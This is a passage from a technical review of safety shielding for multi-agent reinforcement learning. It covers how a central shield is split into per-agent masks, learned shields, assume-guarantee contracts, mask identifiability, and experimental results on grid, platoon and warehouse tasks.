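The separate shields preserve the central shield's deterministic safety guarantee because they permit only executions that it would also permit. Each rectangle starts inside the set of joint actions that the central shield permits, and it grows only if the larger rectangle still fits in that set. Each agent's shield also stays synchronised with the central shield because the next shield state is never ambiguous. The agents always have a permitted action, since each rectangle contains at least the joint action it started from.

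The theorem assumes that the environment never makes an action unavailable. Suppose two situations look identical to the agents, but the only possible joint action is (0,1) in one and (1,0) in the other. A central shield can permit both joint actions, so the agents always have one they can take. Separate masks that permit both must also permit (0,0) and (1,1). If the shield forbids those, the masks have to exclude (0,1) or (1,0), which leaves the agents with no available action in one of the two situations. Many standard learning problems satisfy the assumption because agents can still choose a move that can't succeed, such as walking into a wall, and it has no effect.

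If the central shield satisfies both conditions everywhere, the algorithm keeps all of the shield's joint actions. Otherwise, the theorem guarantees safety and at least one joint action per state. Melcer and colleagues do not claim that the resulting split is the best possible.

### Masks that are safe against every teammate action

The cautious masks that leave both trains waiting permit an action only if it is safe whatever the teammates do. The algorithm's test is weaker because it checks an action only against those the teammates' masks permit. Any action that passes the cautious test also passes this one, provided that it causes no ambiguity. If the shield is unambiguous, the algorithm's masks therefore permit every action that the cautious masks permit, and may permit more.

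Cautious masks can rule out every action. In the aisle example, with both robots at speed 2 and five free cells between them, the central shield permits both to brake, or one to brake while the other holds its speed. But no action is safe against everything the other robot might do, because if one robot accelerates, they will collide even if the other brakes. The cautious masks are therefore empty, and a cautious design would have to keep the robots out of this state altogether. The algorithm instead gives one robot the right of way, so that robot may brake or hold and the other must brake.

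Adalat and colleagues ran into the same problem in three of their six test environments, where cautious masks could not enforce the chosen safety properties. One was a warehouse in which an empty robot must not keep blocking a robot that is carrying a requested shelf. In some states the two robots have to make compatible moves in the same step, and no move by the empty robot is safe against every move the loaded one might make. Suitable rectangles still exist, since the masks that the paper eventually certifies for the same tasks also form rectangles, but those masks take into account what the teammates have undertaken to do.

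One advantage of cautious masks is that if train 1 waits, the trains won't collide even if train 2 ignores its shield. Under {0,1} × {0}, train 1 may enter the section because train 2's mask forbids train 2 from entering, so the guarantee depends on both shields working.

### Tests with two agents

Melcer and colleagues tested their method on the four grid maps that ElSayed-Aly and colleagues had used, with two agents that had to swap places. Each agent could move in four directions or stay. The agents received 100 points for reaching their goals, lost 10 for hitting a wall and lost one for an ordinary step. Without a shield, they lost 30 for a collision. One central shield served all four maps because it depended only on the agents' relative position. The shield was unambiguous, since each relative position occurred in only one shield state, but it was not fully Cartesian.

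The central shield permitted an average of 23.30 of the 25 joint actions, and the separate shields kept 22.07 of those, or about 95%. The average number of blocked joint actions rose by 72%, from 1.70 to 2.93. The loss is concentrated where the agents are close together. For example, if they are two cells apart in a straight line, the only unsafe joint action is for both to step into the cell between them. A central shield can permit the other 24 joint actions, but separate shields must forbid one agent from taking that step whatever the other does, which leaves 20. The averages cover all shield states, including many in which the agents are too far apart to collide, and are not weighted by how often the agents visit each state.

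The agents learned independently with Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state. Each ran for 2.5 million steps, with ten random seeds for every combination of map, starting rule and shield. The table gives the average return in testing with its standard error.

| Start | Map | Central shield | Separate shields | No shield | Collisions without a shield, per 100 episodes |
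|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | ISR | 90.4 ± 0.6 | 89.9 ± 0.5 | 90.0 ± 0.6 | 12.3 |
| Fixed | MIT | 72.0 ± 0.8 | 71.6 ± 0.3 | 72.8 ± 0.5 | 0 |
| Fixed | Pentagon | 89.0 ± 0.4 | 82.0 ± 5.8 | 89.7 ± 0.3 | 4.8 |
| Fixed | SUNY | 83.3 ± 1.4 | 86.6 ± 0.6 | 86.2 ± 0.4 | 0 |
| Random | ISR | 78.6 ± 2.2 | 76.1 ± 2.0 | 83.6 ± 1.4 | 2.0 |
| Random | MIT | 82.6 ± 0.2 | 83.2 ± 0.2 | 81.4 ± 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Random | Pentagon | 88.4 ± 0.5 | 80.3 ± 3.5 | 89.1 ± 0.3 | 0.9 |
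| Random | SUNY | 78.1 ± 0.4 | 73.1 ± 1.7 | 77.3 ± 0.4 | 0.4 |

Melcer (2024) reports that agents with either kind of shield never collided in training or testing. Agents that trained without a shield collided thousands of times during training, but on two of the maps with fixed starts they did not collide in testing, so the test results alone would be weak evidence of safety.

The 2022 paper concludes that neither kind of shield consistently performs better. That is fair for ISR and MIT, but on Pentagon the agents with separate shields scored seven to eight points lower than those with the central shield. With fixed starts, the standard error of 5.8 over ten seeds implies a standard deviation of about 18 points between runs, so the gap could be due to a few bad runs. With random starts, the gaps on Pentagon and SUNY are harder to dismiss because both are more than twice their standard error.

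These gaps seem to come from learning rather than from the masks. When agents that had trained under the central shield switched to separate shields for testing, their Pentagon scores fell only from 89.0 to 87.8 with fixed starts and from 88.4 to 87.8 with random starts. Agents could therefore perform almost as well under the separate masks, but those that trained under them did not always learn to do so.

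Removing the shields after training was much more damaging. On Pentagon with fixed starts, agents trained under the central shield had 66.9 collisions per 100 episodes, while those trained under separate shields had 5.4, close to the 4.8 of agents that had never had a shield. The central shield had let its agents rely on a correction that required both agents' choices.

### Momentum and hidden speed

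The grid agents can always stop, so Melcer and colleagues added a task in which agents cannot. Two particles have to pass each other diagonally without colliding, crossing or moving more than ten units apart in either dimension. Each action changes a particle's previous movement instead of setting a new one. On average, the central shield allowed 21.67 joint actions and the separate shields allowed 20.81.

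In one version, the agents could see their relative position and speed. Both kinds of shield then gave identical average returns, 91.6 with fixed starts and 94.6 with random ones. In the other version, the agents saw only their relative position and had no memory, so they couldn't tell how fast they were approaching each other. They averaged 34.3 violations per 100 episodes with fixed starts and 115.7 with random starts when unshielded, but had none with either kind of shield. The shields calculated the speed from successive positions. Each agent could also use these positions to determine the shield's next state without knowing what the other agent had done.

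In this version, agents with separate shields outperformed those with the central shield, averaging 82.8 against 70.9 with fixed starts and 80.5 against 70.8 with random ones. Each average covers 50 seeds, so the difference with random starts is unlikely to be due to chance. The paper does not explain the advantage, but the result shows that permitting more joint actions does not always help agents learn.

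### What tests with two agents cannot show

Both tasks involve only two agents, and the loss from splitting can increase with the number of agents. If at most one of $n$ trains may enter a section of track, there are $n+1$ safe joint actions. Separate masks can keep only two of them, because they can let only one train choose whether to enter. That is two out of three for two trains, but two out of 11 for ten. The 95% figure from the grid maps therefore cannot be extended to a crowded warehouse.

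The right of way also matters more in larger groups, because an agent that must give way to several others may have only one permitted action for long periods. A safety property does not guarantee that the agent ever gets its turn, and a train whose mask is {0} will wait for as long as the state stays the same. One remedy is to add a shared clock to the state and give train 1 priority on even steps and train 2 on odd ones. This works without messages if the clocks agree.

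The method also requires synthesising a central shield first. For two agents, this shield had 71,130 states on the grid and 170,348 in the momentum task, before duplicate and unreachable states were removed. Producing the shields on a laptop took 273 seconds for the grid and 326 seconds for the momentum task, and most of that time was spent on central synthesis. Splitting took under 30 seconds on the grid, and its running time grows only linearly with the number of pairs of shield state and observation. However, those pairs multiply as agents are added, and checking one new action in a group of ten agents with five actions each can involve almost two million joint actions.

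Building an accurate model is also difficult. Even for simple tasks, Melcer and colleagues wrote several versions of their environment models with "subtle but serious bugs" before they had correct ones. A split shield inherits any such error from the central shield.

### Learning the masks from collisions

*Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2025) removes both the central shield and the model. The agents receive no description of the environment or the safety property, and learn that a joint action is unsafe only after taking it.

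For each agent, a neural network gives every action a safety score $F_i(s,a_i)$ between 0 and 1, and the agent's mask contains the actions that score above 0.5. The method combines these scores into a joint score,

$$F(s,a) = \max\big(D(s,a),\ \min_i F_i(s,a_i)\big),$$

and trains it to be close to 1 for safe joint actions and close to 0 for unsafe ones. The joint score can never be lower than the lowest individual score. If it is correctly below 0.5 for an unsafe joint action, at least one agent's score must be below 0.5 too, and that agent's mask blocks the action. The function $D$, also a neural network, deals with joint actions that are safe but do not fit into the rectangle. With the two trains, the masks {0,1} × {0} exclude (0,1) even though it is safe. Without $D$, the only way to give all three safe joint actions a high score would be to give action 1 a high score for both trains,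 which would also let (1,1) through.

Each agent's scores are divided by its highest score, so at least one action always scores 1 and no mask is empty. A training penalty also discourages solutions that rely entirely on $D$, because training would otherwise do little to make the masks permit more than one action. Each agent scores only its own actions, so computing the masks for ten agents with five actions each takes 50 scores rather than checks on almost ten million joint actions.

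The tests again used pairs of agents, in one of the grid maps and in two layouts of Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a cramped kitchen. Over ten trials, the number of unsafe actions per episode fell to zero in every setting for agents with learned shields. In Overcooked, unshielded agents still collided late in training, and agents given a large penalty for collisions failed to learn a useful policy. Agents with learned shields earned almost as much reward as unshielded ones.

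This is no longer a deterministic guarantee. The proof that the masks are safe applies only if the joint score has been learned correctly, but training minimises the average error over situations the agents have encountered. One unsafe joint action with a score above 0.5 can be enough for a collision, and nothing rules that out in a state the agents have never visited. The agents cannot be kept safe during training, because they learn from their violations. The method also requires every agent to see the full state, and it assumes that a safe joint action exists in every state. That excludes vehicles with momentum, which can reach a state where they can no longer stop in time. Melcer and colleagues suggest treating actions that lead to such states as unsafe, but leave this to future work.

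## Can agents rely on one another's promises without communicating?

Under the masks {0,1} × {0}, train 1 relies on train 2 to wait. The splitting algorithm produced this reliance as a by-product, whereas assume-guarantee reasoning starts from reliance between agents. Each agent has a local obligation, a safety property it must keep, and the designers prove that each agent can keep its obligation as long as the others keep theirs. Together, the obligations form a contract. If they imply the whole group's safety property, each agent can follow its own mask and the group stays safe.

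Proofs based on agents' promises can go wrong when two agents each rely on the other. One method avoids this by putting the agents in order, and a newer one certifies all the obligations at once.

### Promises in a fixed order

Brorholt and colleagues applied the ordered method to their platoon of ten cars, which drive in a line and are numbered from the back. The environment drives car 10, the leader, and an agent drives each of the others. Each agent sees its own car's speed, the speed of the car in front and the gap between them.

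Making each car responsible for its own gap, with a shield computed from those three variables, works only for car 1. In the model, two cars that touch come to a standstill and stop responding to their agents. Car 5 cannot prevent car 4 from running into it, and after a collision it can no longer keep its distance from car 6, which might reverse into it. Letting car 5 see the gap behind it does not help, because it still cannot control car 4.

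Car 5 can have a shield if it can assume that car 4 will not hit it. Car 4's shield guarantees this, assuming that car 3 will not hit car 4, and so on back to car 1, which has no car behind it and needs no assumption. Brorholt and colleagues point out that human drivers reason the same way.

In the usual notation, $\langle A \rangle\, C\, \langle G \rangle$ means that component $C$ guarantees $G$ under assumption $A$. With $\varphi_i$ for the obligation of agent $i$, the ordered rule requires

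$$\langle \varphi_1 \wedge \dots \wedge \varphi_{i-1} \rangle \ \text{agent } i \ \langle \varphi_i \rangle \quad \text{for every agent } i.$$

To compute the shield of agent $i$, the solver uses a model without the transitions that the earlier agents' obligations rule out. For car 5, this removes the rear-end collisions. The proof takes the agents in order. Agent 1 keeps $\varphi_1$ whatever the others do. Agent 2 keeps $\varphi_2$ whenever $\varphi_1$ holds, which agent 1 ensures. The same argument applies to each later agent. An earlier agent's shield may be stricter than its obligation requires, but this only removes behaviour, so it cannot introduce a violation.

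An agent sees only some of the variables, so several states may look the same to it. Its shield can treat an observation as safe only if every state matching that observation is safe. This is the same caution as in masks that are safe against every teammate action, but it covers hidden variables instead of teammates' actions.

An obligation can also be stricter than the group's own safety property. In the chemical plant, ten production units pass material through a network to two consumers. No tank may reach 50 litres, and units 9 and 10, which supply the consumers, must never run empty. Unit 9 cannot promise this alone, because its one outside supplier cannot cover the highest possible demand. The researchers therefore required every unit never to run empty. Units 1 to 3 can keep this obligation by buying from outside suppliers. Units 4 and 5 rely on units 1 to 3, and the later units rely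 on those before them.

The computation is fast because each shield covers only what one agent sees. A shield for one car, with gaps of up to 200 metres, took 6.5 seconds to compute, and the same shield works for all nine controlled cars once the variables are renamed. The plant needed two kinds of shield, for units with one or two outgoing flows, and both together took less than a second. If speeds are divided into steps of two metres per second and gaps into steps of one metre, a single car's view has about 50,000 states, compared with more than $10^{32}$ for the whole platoon.

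The researchers had to supply the obligations themselves. They call finding obligations "an art", though they report that natural choices often exist, and they leave an automatic search to future work.

### Learning in the opposite order

The guarantees also make learning easier. Once the shields rule out rear-end collisions, nothing a car does can affect the car in front of it. Car 9 therefore only has to respond to car 10 and can learn first. Car 8 then learns to drive behind car 9, whose policy is already finished, and the remaining cars learn in turn. Brorholt and colleagues call this cascading learning. The agents learn from the front of the platoon to the back, the reverse of the order used in the safety proof. In the plant, too, unit 10 learns first, although its safety depends on the units before it.

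Cascading learning requires that the agents' influence on one another form no loops. Each agent then trains under the conditions it will meet in operation, because every agent that affects it already has its final policy. If each agent also finds its best policy, and that policy is unique, the result is Pareto optimal, meaning that no change can benefit one agent without making another worse off. The group as a whole may still do worse than it could, because each car minimises only its own gap. A car near the front might drive jerkily and force every car behind it to leave more room.

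In the platoon, the cost is the sum of the nine gaps over a 100-second episode. The cascading policies' best cost corresponds to an average gap of about 29 metres, compared with about 80 metres for cars acting at random under the same shields. The researchers also trained MAPPO without shields, adding a penalty of 1,600 for every unsafe step. Its costs were often above 100,000, mainly because of the penalties, but its best policy reached 16,854, an average gap of less than 19 metres. They found that under this policy the cars drove very close together, risking a crash. The shielded cars had no violations in evaluation.

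Safety therefore reduced the platoon's performance somewhat compared with the best unshielded policy. In the plant, it did not reduce performance by this measure, as cascading learning reached a lower cost (172) than the best MAPPO policy (291).

### When promises form a loop

Suppose both trains have an obligation to ensure that no collision happens, and both can see the whole track. If train 1 may rely on train 2's obligation, the solver removes every collision from train 1's model. No action by train 1 can then cause harm in the model, so its mask is {0,1}. The same reasoning gives train 2 the mask {0,1}. Each proof is valid under its assumption, but the two masks together permit (1,1).

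Ordering the trains prevents this. If train 1 comes first, it cannot assume anything and has to wait, so its mask is {0}. Train 2 can rely on train 1, so its mask is {0,1}. Reversing the order gives train 1 the right of way instead.

However, some groups have no suitable order. If the platoon drives around a circular road, for example, every car has another behind it. Each car can keep its gap only if the car behind does not hit it, so no car's promise can be established first. The group can still be safe. Suppose no car has hit another so far and every car has room to stop. If each car then chooses only accelerations that leave it room to stop whatever permitted action the car in front takes, no cars collide in the next step and every car still has room to stop. The same argument applies to every later step.

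This reasoning is not circular because each car relies on what the others have done so far and may do in the current step, not on a guarantee about the whole future. *Automated Synthesis of Controllers for Search and Rescue from Temporal Logic Specifications* (2013) avoids the same circularity for two components by induction. If one component has kept its guarantee so far, it must still be possible to satisfy the other's assumption after the next step. The proof also requires a starting point from which both components can keep their guarantees.

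Induction of this kind works for safety properties because a violation happens at some specific step. It can fail for liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens. Suppose two trains each promise to leave a junction eventually if the other does. Both can wait forever without breaking their promises, and there is no first step at which anything went wrong. *Symbolic construction of GR(1) contracts for synchronous systems with full information* (2015) describes how proof methods dealt with this. Misra and Chandy's early method covered safety properties. Stark later gave a rule for liveness promises that do not form a loop, and McMillan gave one for circular reasoning about liveness.

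Another solution is to require each agent to keep its promise without the others' help. *Contract-Based Distributed Synthesis in Two-Objective Parity Games* (Anand, Nayak and Schmuck, 2023) gives the example of two factory robots that collect material from the same cell. Robot 1 cannot do its job if robot 2 stays there forever, so robot 2 must promise to leave eventually each time it enters, and must be able to keep this promise whatever robot 1 does. Only robot 2's own task may depend on robot 1's cooperation.

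Anand and colleagues compute such contracts instead of taking them as given. Each robot works out what it needs from the other, adds the other's needs to its own duties, and recalculates. The negotiation always ends, and it finds a contract whenever the robots can achieve their tasks together. Its running time is polynomial in the size of the game graph, but that graph contains the positions of both robots. The method covers only two players who take turns.

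### Certifying every obligation at once

Adalat and colleagues allow loops among any number of agents that act simultaneously. They restrict obligations to safety properties and replace the ordered rule with

$$\Big\langle \bigwedge_{j \neq i} \varphi_j \Big\rangle \ \text{agent } i \ \langle \varphi_i \rangle \quad \text{for every agent } i.$$

Each agent may rely on the promises of all the others. If the designers checked the agents separately, this would allow the faulty proof about the trains, so the method checks the whole contract in a single calculation.

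The obligations are formulas in a logic that can express "always", "in the next step" and "this holds until that happens, or forever if it never happens". Each agent's obligation may mention only certain facts, such as whether its own gap is safe. The first test of a contract is whether its obligations are strong enough to logically imply the group's safety property, so that every execution that satisfies all the obligations also satisfies the property.

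The second test is whether the agents can keep the contract. A program turns each obligation into a finite automaton that follows the execution and enters a bad state when the obligation can no longer be kept. It then combines the environment with all the automata. A state of this product has the form

$$x = (s, q_1, \dots, q_n),$$

where $s$ is the state of the environment and $q_i$ records what has happened so far that matters to agent $i$'s obligation.

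Starting with all product states, the solver repeatedly applies the operator

$$F(W) = \{x : \text{no } q_i \text{ is bad, and some rectangle at } x \text{ has all its successors in } W\}.$$

This calculation is the same as the one for the winning region, but with rectangles in place of joint actions. The states that remain form the greatest fixed point, and the contract is certified if this set contains the starting state. For each state in the set, the program then selects one action rectangle guaranteed to keep the group within the set. Each agent's side of that rectangle becomes its local mask, a step called projection.

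The faulty proof fails this test because, with masks {0,1} × {0,1}, the rectangle would contain (1,1), and the solver would find that one of its successors violates both obligations.

A single joint action is also a rectangle, with one action for each agent. A state therefore remains after the calculation exactly when a central controller could meet all the obligations from there. Using separate masks loses no safe starting states and only reduces the choice of actions within them. But the solver has to do at least as much work as for a central shield, because the product contains both the full state of the group and the automata. The ordered method avoids this by processing one agent's variables at a time, which is why it can handle ten cars.

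### The two trains, worked through

For the two trains, suppose the contract requires nothing of agent 1 and requires agent 2 to always play 0. This contract passes the first test, since (1,1) cannot happen if agent 2 never plays 1.

The obligation refers to an action, so the state has to record the last joint action. This gives five states, one for the start and one for each of the four joint actions. Agent 2's automaton has two states, "kept" and "broken", and moves permanently to "broken" when agent 2 plays 1. Seven combinations of these states can occur. The obligation is intact in three of them, the start and the states reached by (0,0) and (1,0). It is broken in the other four, one for each joint action.

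The first round removes the four broken states. In the second round, the solver looks for a suitable rectangle in each remaining state. The joint actions (0,0) and (1,0) lead to states in which the obligation is still intact, while (0,1) and (1,1) lead to removed states, so the possible rectangles are {0} × {0}, {1} × {0} and {0,1} × {0}. Each remaining state has at least one, so the second round removes nothing and the calculation stops. The starting state is in the remaining set, so the contract is certified.

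Adalat and colleagues select the rectangle whose masks have the largest total size. Here that is {0,1} × {0}, with a total of three, so (1,0) is available.

If the agents' only obligation were to avoid (1,1), the rectangles {0,1} × {0} and {0} × {0,1} would tie. A fixed ordering of the actions would decide between them regardless of reward, whereas the extra promise makes the choice deliberate.

This example does not need a mutual proof, because agent 2 can keep its promise on its own. Pressure Plate, one of the six test environments, does not need one either. In it, two agents hold doors open by standing on plates while a third, the runner, crosses to a goal. The safety rule is that the runner must always have a way back until it reaches the goal. The two holders promise to stay on their plates until then, and the runner relies on them. An ordered proof could begin with the holders and end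 with the runner.

Level-Based Foraging is a better example of mutual reliance. Two agents have to pick up an item that is too heavy for one, and the safety rule forbids failed attempts. When both stand beside the item, each has six actions, one of which is "load". Of the 36 joint actions, 26 are safe: the one in which both load and the 25 in which neither does. An agent that loads can avoid a failed attempt only if its partner loads in the same step. If each agent must promise never to make a failed attempt, neither can guarantee its promise without already relying on the other's, unless it gives up loading. Designers could remove this circular dependence by rewriting the promises as rules about each agent's own actions, but they would have to work out those rules first.

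The example also shows why larger masks can be worse. The largest rectangle contains the 25 joint actions in which neither agent loads, but excludes the only joint action that earns a reward. Adding an obligation to load whenever both agents stand beside the item would leave only the rewarded action. Adalat and colleagues include obligations about cooperative loading among their candidates, and they select contracts by reward rather than by mask size.

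### What the three theorems guarantee

If a contract is certified and every agent always acts within its mask, the soundness theorem guarantees that all the obligations and the group's safety property hold on every possible execution. The proof uses the same induction as the one for a single agent's shield. The agents don't need to exchange messages during the run if each can work out its own mask from its observations, a condition called local mask identifiability. The theorem does not cover cases where an agent breaks its promise.

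Combining guarantees weakens them if each holds only with some probability, but not if each holds on every execution. *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams* (Klukas and Neary, 2026) uses contracts that require each subtask to succeed with a given probability within a time limit. If six subtasks in a chain are each guaranteed a 99% success rate, the whole chain is guaranteed only about 94%. The teams completed all their final evaluation episodes in three environments, but their success rates were estimated from trial runs and are not certified lower bounds. The agents also rely on messages to know when a teammate has finished a subtask, and only one subtask runs at a time.

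Adalat and colleagues' optimal-recovery theorem gives a condition under which restricting agents to a library of certified contracts does not lower the best return they can achieve safely. It is enough for the masks of at least one contract in the library to permit a best safe policy that picks one definite joint action in every state. In the train example, a library containing "agent 2 always plays 0" meets the condition because that contract permits (1,0).

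Whoever builds the library has the difficult task of meeting the theorem's condition. Adalat and colleagues show that the condition holds if some certified contract permits exactly the best action for each agent in every state the policy reaches. But a designer who could write such a contract would already know the best policy. Even when the condition holds, the theorem guarantees only that the best return is available, not that the agents will find it.

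The safe-switching theorem allows the agents to change contracts during training, but only when the environment resets. Each episode must use one certified contract throughout and begin in a state that the contract's certificate covers.

The train example shows what could go wrong otherwise. Suppose the agents are switching from "agent 2 always plays 0" to "agent 1 always plays 0", and agent 2 switches one step before agent 1. For that step, both agents have the mask {0,1}, agent 1 from the old contract and agent 2 from the new one, so the combination permits (1,1) even though each contract is safe on its own.

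### Choosing contracts by reward

Before training, the program goes through candidate contracts in a fixed order and keeps those that pass both tests. During training, a bandit algorithm repeatedly chooses among them, balancing contracts that have done well against those it has seldom tried. The agents train under each chosen contract for five or ten episodes before the algorithm chooses again. Because the agents keep learning, a contract that gave poor results early may do better later.

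For this reason, old results count for less. After each block, the algorithm multiplies every contract's count $N_C$ and total score by 0.95, then adds the new result to the contract just used. It first tries every contract once. After that, it picks the one with the highest value of

$$\hat\mu_C + \beta \sqrt{\frac{\log\left(1 + \max\{1, \sum_{C'} N_{C'}\}\right)}{N_C}},$$

where $\hat\mu_C$ is the discounted average score and $\beta$ controls how strongly the algorithm favours contracts it has not tried recently.

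For example, suppose contract A always scores 4, contract B always scores 6, and $\beta = 1$. After one block of each, the values are about 5.1 for A and 7.0 for B, so the algorithm chooses B. While it keeps using B, A's count shrinks and its second term grows. After 17 consecutive blocks under B, A has the higher value, so the algorithm tries A again. If the agents have meanwhile learned to perform well under A, the new score can reflect this.

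Safety does not depend on which contract the algorithm chooses, because every option is already certified, so a bad choice only reduces reward. Adalat and colleagues do not prove that the algorithm will settle on the best contract. In Level-Based Foraging they set $\beta$ to zero, because rewards there are rare and repeated trials of safe but unproductive contracts would waste training.

### Results in six environments

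The experiments compare 15 algorithm variants. Eight have no shield, although three of these are designed to limit violations during learning. Five have ordinary shields, including the centrally controlled Shielded-Joint-PPO, and two use contracts. Each variant ran three times in every environment it applied to, with a different random seed and one million steps per run.

| Environment | Safety rule | Controlled agents | Contracts considered | Certified | Kept and stricter than the group rule |
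|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Platoon | Gaps stay within limits | 2 | 12,001 | 22 | 1 |
| Connector | Reserved routes stay clear | 2 | 4,097 | 81 | 1 |
| Flatland | No train becomes deadlocked | 2 | 4,097 | 337 | 2 |
| Level-Based Foraging | No failed attempts to load | 2 | 4,097 | 390 | 1 |
| Pressure Plate | The runner has a way back | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| RWARE (warehouse) | Empty robots give way to loaded ones | 2 | 1,369 | 16 | 0 |

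Where ordinary separate shields could run, agents with contracts earned more reward than agents with those shields, and nearly as much as Shielded-Joint-PPO. This is the main evidence that agents can recover the benefits of central control without a controller. Each setting had only three runs, though, so small differences between the reward curves mean little.

The ordinary separate shields are cautious masks, which cannot enforce the chosen rules in Connector, Pressure Plate or RWARE. In Connector, each agent has to reach a target across a grid, and one agent has a reserved cell on its route. That agent cannot force its teammate off the cell with any action. The teammate could promise to stay away until the first agent has reached its target, but the first agent's ordinary mask cannot account for that promise.

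Adalat and colleagues omitted most ordinary shields from Connector and RWARE. In Pressure Plate, they gave the runner a substitute rule against entering or passing either door, so it cannot reach the goal. This comparison shows that the agents need some form of coordination, but gives little evidence of how good the contracts are.

The 15 variants do not include the splitting algorithm of Melcer and colleagues, which would have been a closer comparison because it also lets one agent's mask depend on another's. Shielded-Joint-PPO ran in all six environments, so each has a central shield, and the algorithm should produce usable masks wherever its assumptions hold. Without this comparison, the experiments do not show how much contracts add to a good split of a central shield.

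The table shows that none of the contracts kept for selection in RWARE is stricter than the group rule, so the masks there come from checking the robots' actions together, not from any additional promise. In the other environments, only one or two of the contracts kept are stricter. Adalat and colleagues describe the Level-Based Foraging library as small, although 390 candidates passed certification. The bandit may therefore have had far fewer distinct options than the certified counts suggest.

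In Pressure Plate, the search considered two candidates and certified one, so the bandit had only one option. The search limit there was one. In four other environments, the number considered was also one more than the limit, which suggests that the search stopped before it ran out of candidates. Only RWARE stayed below its limit. The order in which the program tries candidates can therefore determine which contracts the agents can use.

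Training under contracts took no longer than training under ordinary shields. In the four environments where both ran, training with IPPO, an algorithm in which each agent learns independently, took 0.73 to 1.04 hours with contracts and 0.77 to 1.06 hours with ordinary shields. These times exclude building the library, which requires a separate fixed-point calculation for every candidate that passes the logical test.

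All the default instances have two or three controlled agents. The platoon is much smaller than the one in Brorholt and colleagues' study, with two controlled cars instead of nine, speeds from 0 to 2 and gaps of up to 20. The proof does not limit the number of agents, but the product grows with each added agent or automaton. The experiments do not test whether mutual contracts remain practical in larger groups.

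Several of the rules also prevent inefficiency more than danger. A failed attempt to lift an item wastes a step, and an empty robot that blocks a loaded one delays a delivery. In Connector, RWARE and Level-Based Foraging, the simulator resolves or cancels conflicting moves, so the shields need not prevent physical collisions. Car Platoon is the only one of the six in which breaking the rule can mean a crash. The other rules are still safety properties in the formal sense, and the theorems apply to them as they would to a rule against collisions.

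As with any shield, the guarantee depends on the model. Here the model must be finite, and it must be exact about which states can follow each state and about every fact used in the obligations. For grid worlds, the researchers can take such a model from the simulator's rules. For real cars, they would have to divide continuous speeds and distances into a finite number of states and show that this leaves out no possible outcome.

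The agents communicate during training, though not while an episode is running. Between blocks they must agree on the next contract, and they may also share their returns so that the bandit can calculate the team's score. Longer blocks make these exchanges rarer but slow the search for a good contract. After training, the agents can agree on one contract before deployment and keep it without further messages.

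## What must each agent observe, and when is no decentralised solution available?

An agent that has adopted a contract still has to know which mask applies at each step. Certification does not ensure this, because the calculation uses the full product state and an agent may see only part of it. Adalat and colleagues therefore define a separate condition, local mask identifiability. For each agent $i$ there must be a function $f_i$ such that

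$$f_i(\mathcal{C}, o_i^0, \dots, o_i^t) = M_i(x_t)$$

at every step $t$ of every execution that can occur under the contract. Here $\mathcal{C}$ is the contract in force, $o_i^0, \dots, o_i^t$ are the agent's observations so far, and $M_i(x_t)$ is its mask in product state $x_t$. In other words, if two executions look the same to an agent, its mask must be the same in both. The agent doesn't have to know the state or the other agents' masks.

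### From a full view to an ambiguous one

The condition always holds if every agent sees the full state, because each agent can then run the automata for all the obligations itself, track the product state and look up its mask. Adalat and colleagues work with fully observable games and assume that each agent has enough extra information to recover its mask. Their experiments therefore don't show how often the condition holds when agents see less.

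The 2022 splitting algorithm assumes less than this. All agents see the same label, such as their relative position, and they stay synchronised as long as that label determines the shield's next state.

Agents with different private views can also have identifiable masks. Each car in the platoon, for example, observes everything its own mask depends on. Under the contract "agent 2 always plays 0", the two trains don't need to observe anything, because their masks never change.

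Private views can also leave a mask ambiguous. Suppose two robots are carrying a sheet of glass and each must sidestep to its own left or right. The glass breaks unless they choose the same side when facing the same way and opposite sides when facing each other. Robot 1 can see which way robot 2 is facing, but robot 2 can't see robot 1.

One safe set of masks makes robot 1 always step left. Robot 2 must then step left in one case and right in the other, but it can't tell the cases apart. Another safe set makes robot 2 always step left while robot 1 adjusts. This works because robot 2's mask is constant and robot 1 observes enough to work out its own. Identifiability therefore depends on which masks the designers choose as well as on what the agents observe.

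Suppose instead that the robots face east or west and each has a compass but cannot see the other. Both can follow the rule "step north", although neither can detect whether they face the same way. Without compasses or sight, no rule works. If both always step left, they fail when they face each other, and if one steps left and the other right, they fail when they face the same way. Memory doesn't help, because the robots never observe anything that distinguishes the two cases. A central controller with a camera could detect which way each robot faces and tell it which way to step.

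### Choosing masks for agents that see different things

The problem of the robot that can see and the robot that can't comes, in abstract form, from the 2024 paper by Melcer and colleagues. Their method covers agents with different observations, including groups in which no agent sees everything that matters for safety. It starts from a central shield:

1. For every state, list the largest safe rectangles, meaning those to which no further action can be added safely.
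2. Choose one rectangle for each state.
3. For each observation an agent might make, find all the states that could produce it. Permit only the actions that the agent's side of the chosen rectangle contains in every one of those states.
4. Check that each agent has at least one permitted action after every observation.

The resulting masks are safe because the states that each agent considers in step 3 always include the true state. Each agent's mask therefore lies within its side of the rectangle for the true state, so any combination of the agents' actions lies within that rectangle, which the central shield permits.

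Step 2 is the difficult step. A simple version of the method picks rectangles arbitrarily, so it may pick the one in which robot 1 always steps left. Robot 2 then has no action permitted in both cases, and the method fails even though another choice would have worked. Trying every choice is impractical because two options in each of 100 states already give about $10^{30}$ combinations.

Melcer and colleagues instead write the choice as a logical formula and give it to a SAT solver, a program that looks for values that make the formula true. One group of clauses requires a rectangle for every state. Another removes an action from an agent's mask if the chosen rectangle excludes it in any state that could produce the agent's observation. The last requires at least one allowed action after every observation. If the solver finds no solution, the designers learn this before the agents start to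 move.

Such a failure does not prove that the agents have no safe rules. The method requires usable masks in every state that the central shield might allow, including states that more cautious agents would never enter. Suppose the robots could avoid picking up the glass. The central shield would still permit them to pick it up, because a central controller could carry it safely, and the method would then require masks that blind robots cannot have. A decentralised shield that forbids picking up the glass would be safe, but this method would not find that shield.

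Melcer and colleagues also give agents memory by treating an agent's last few observations as one longer observation. In the momentum task with hidden speeds, both versions of the method fail without memory but succeed when each agent remembers one past observation.

### The value of one remembered step

Two new tasks test agents whose observations differ. In the first, agents on the familiar grid maps see each other only within two cells. Even the simple version of the method works here, because an agent can't tell states apart only when the other agent is more than two cells away, and every action is safe at that distance.

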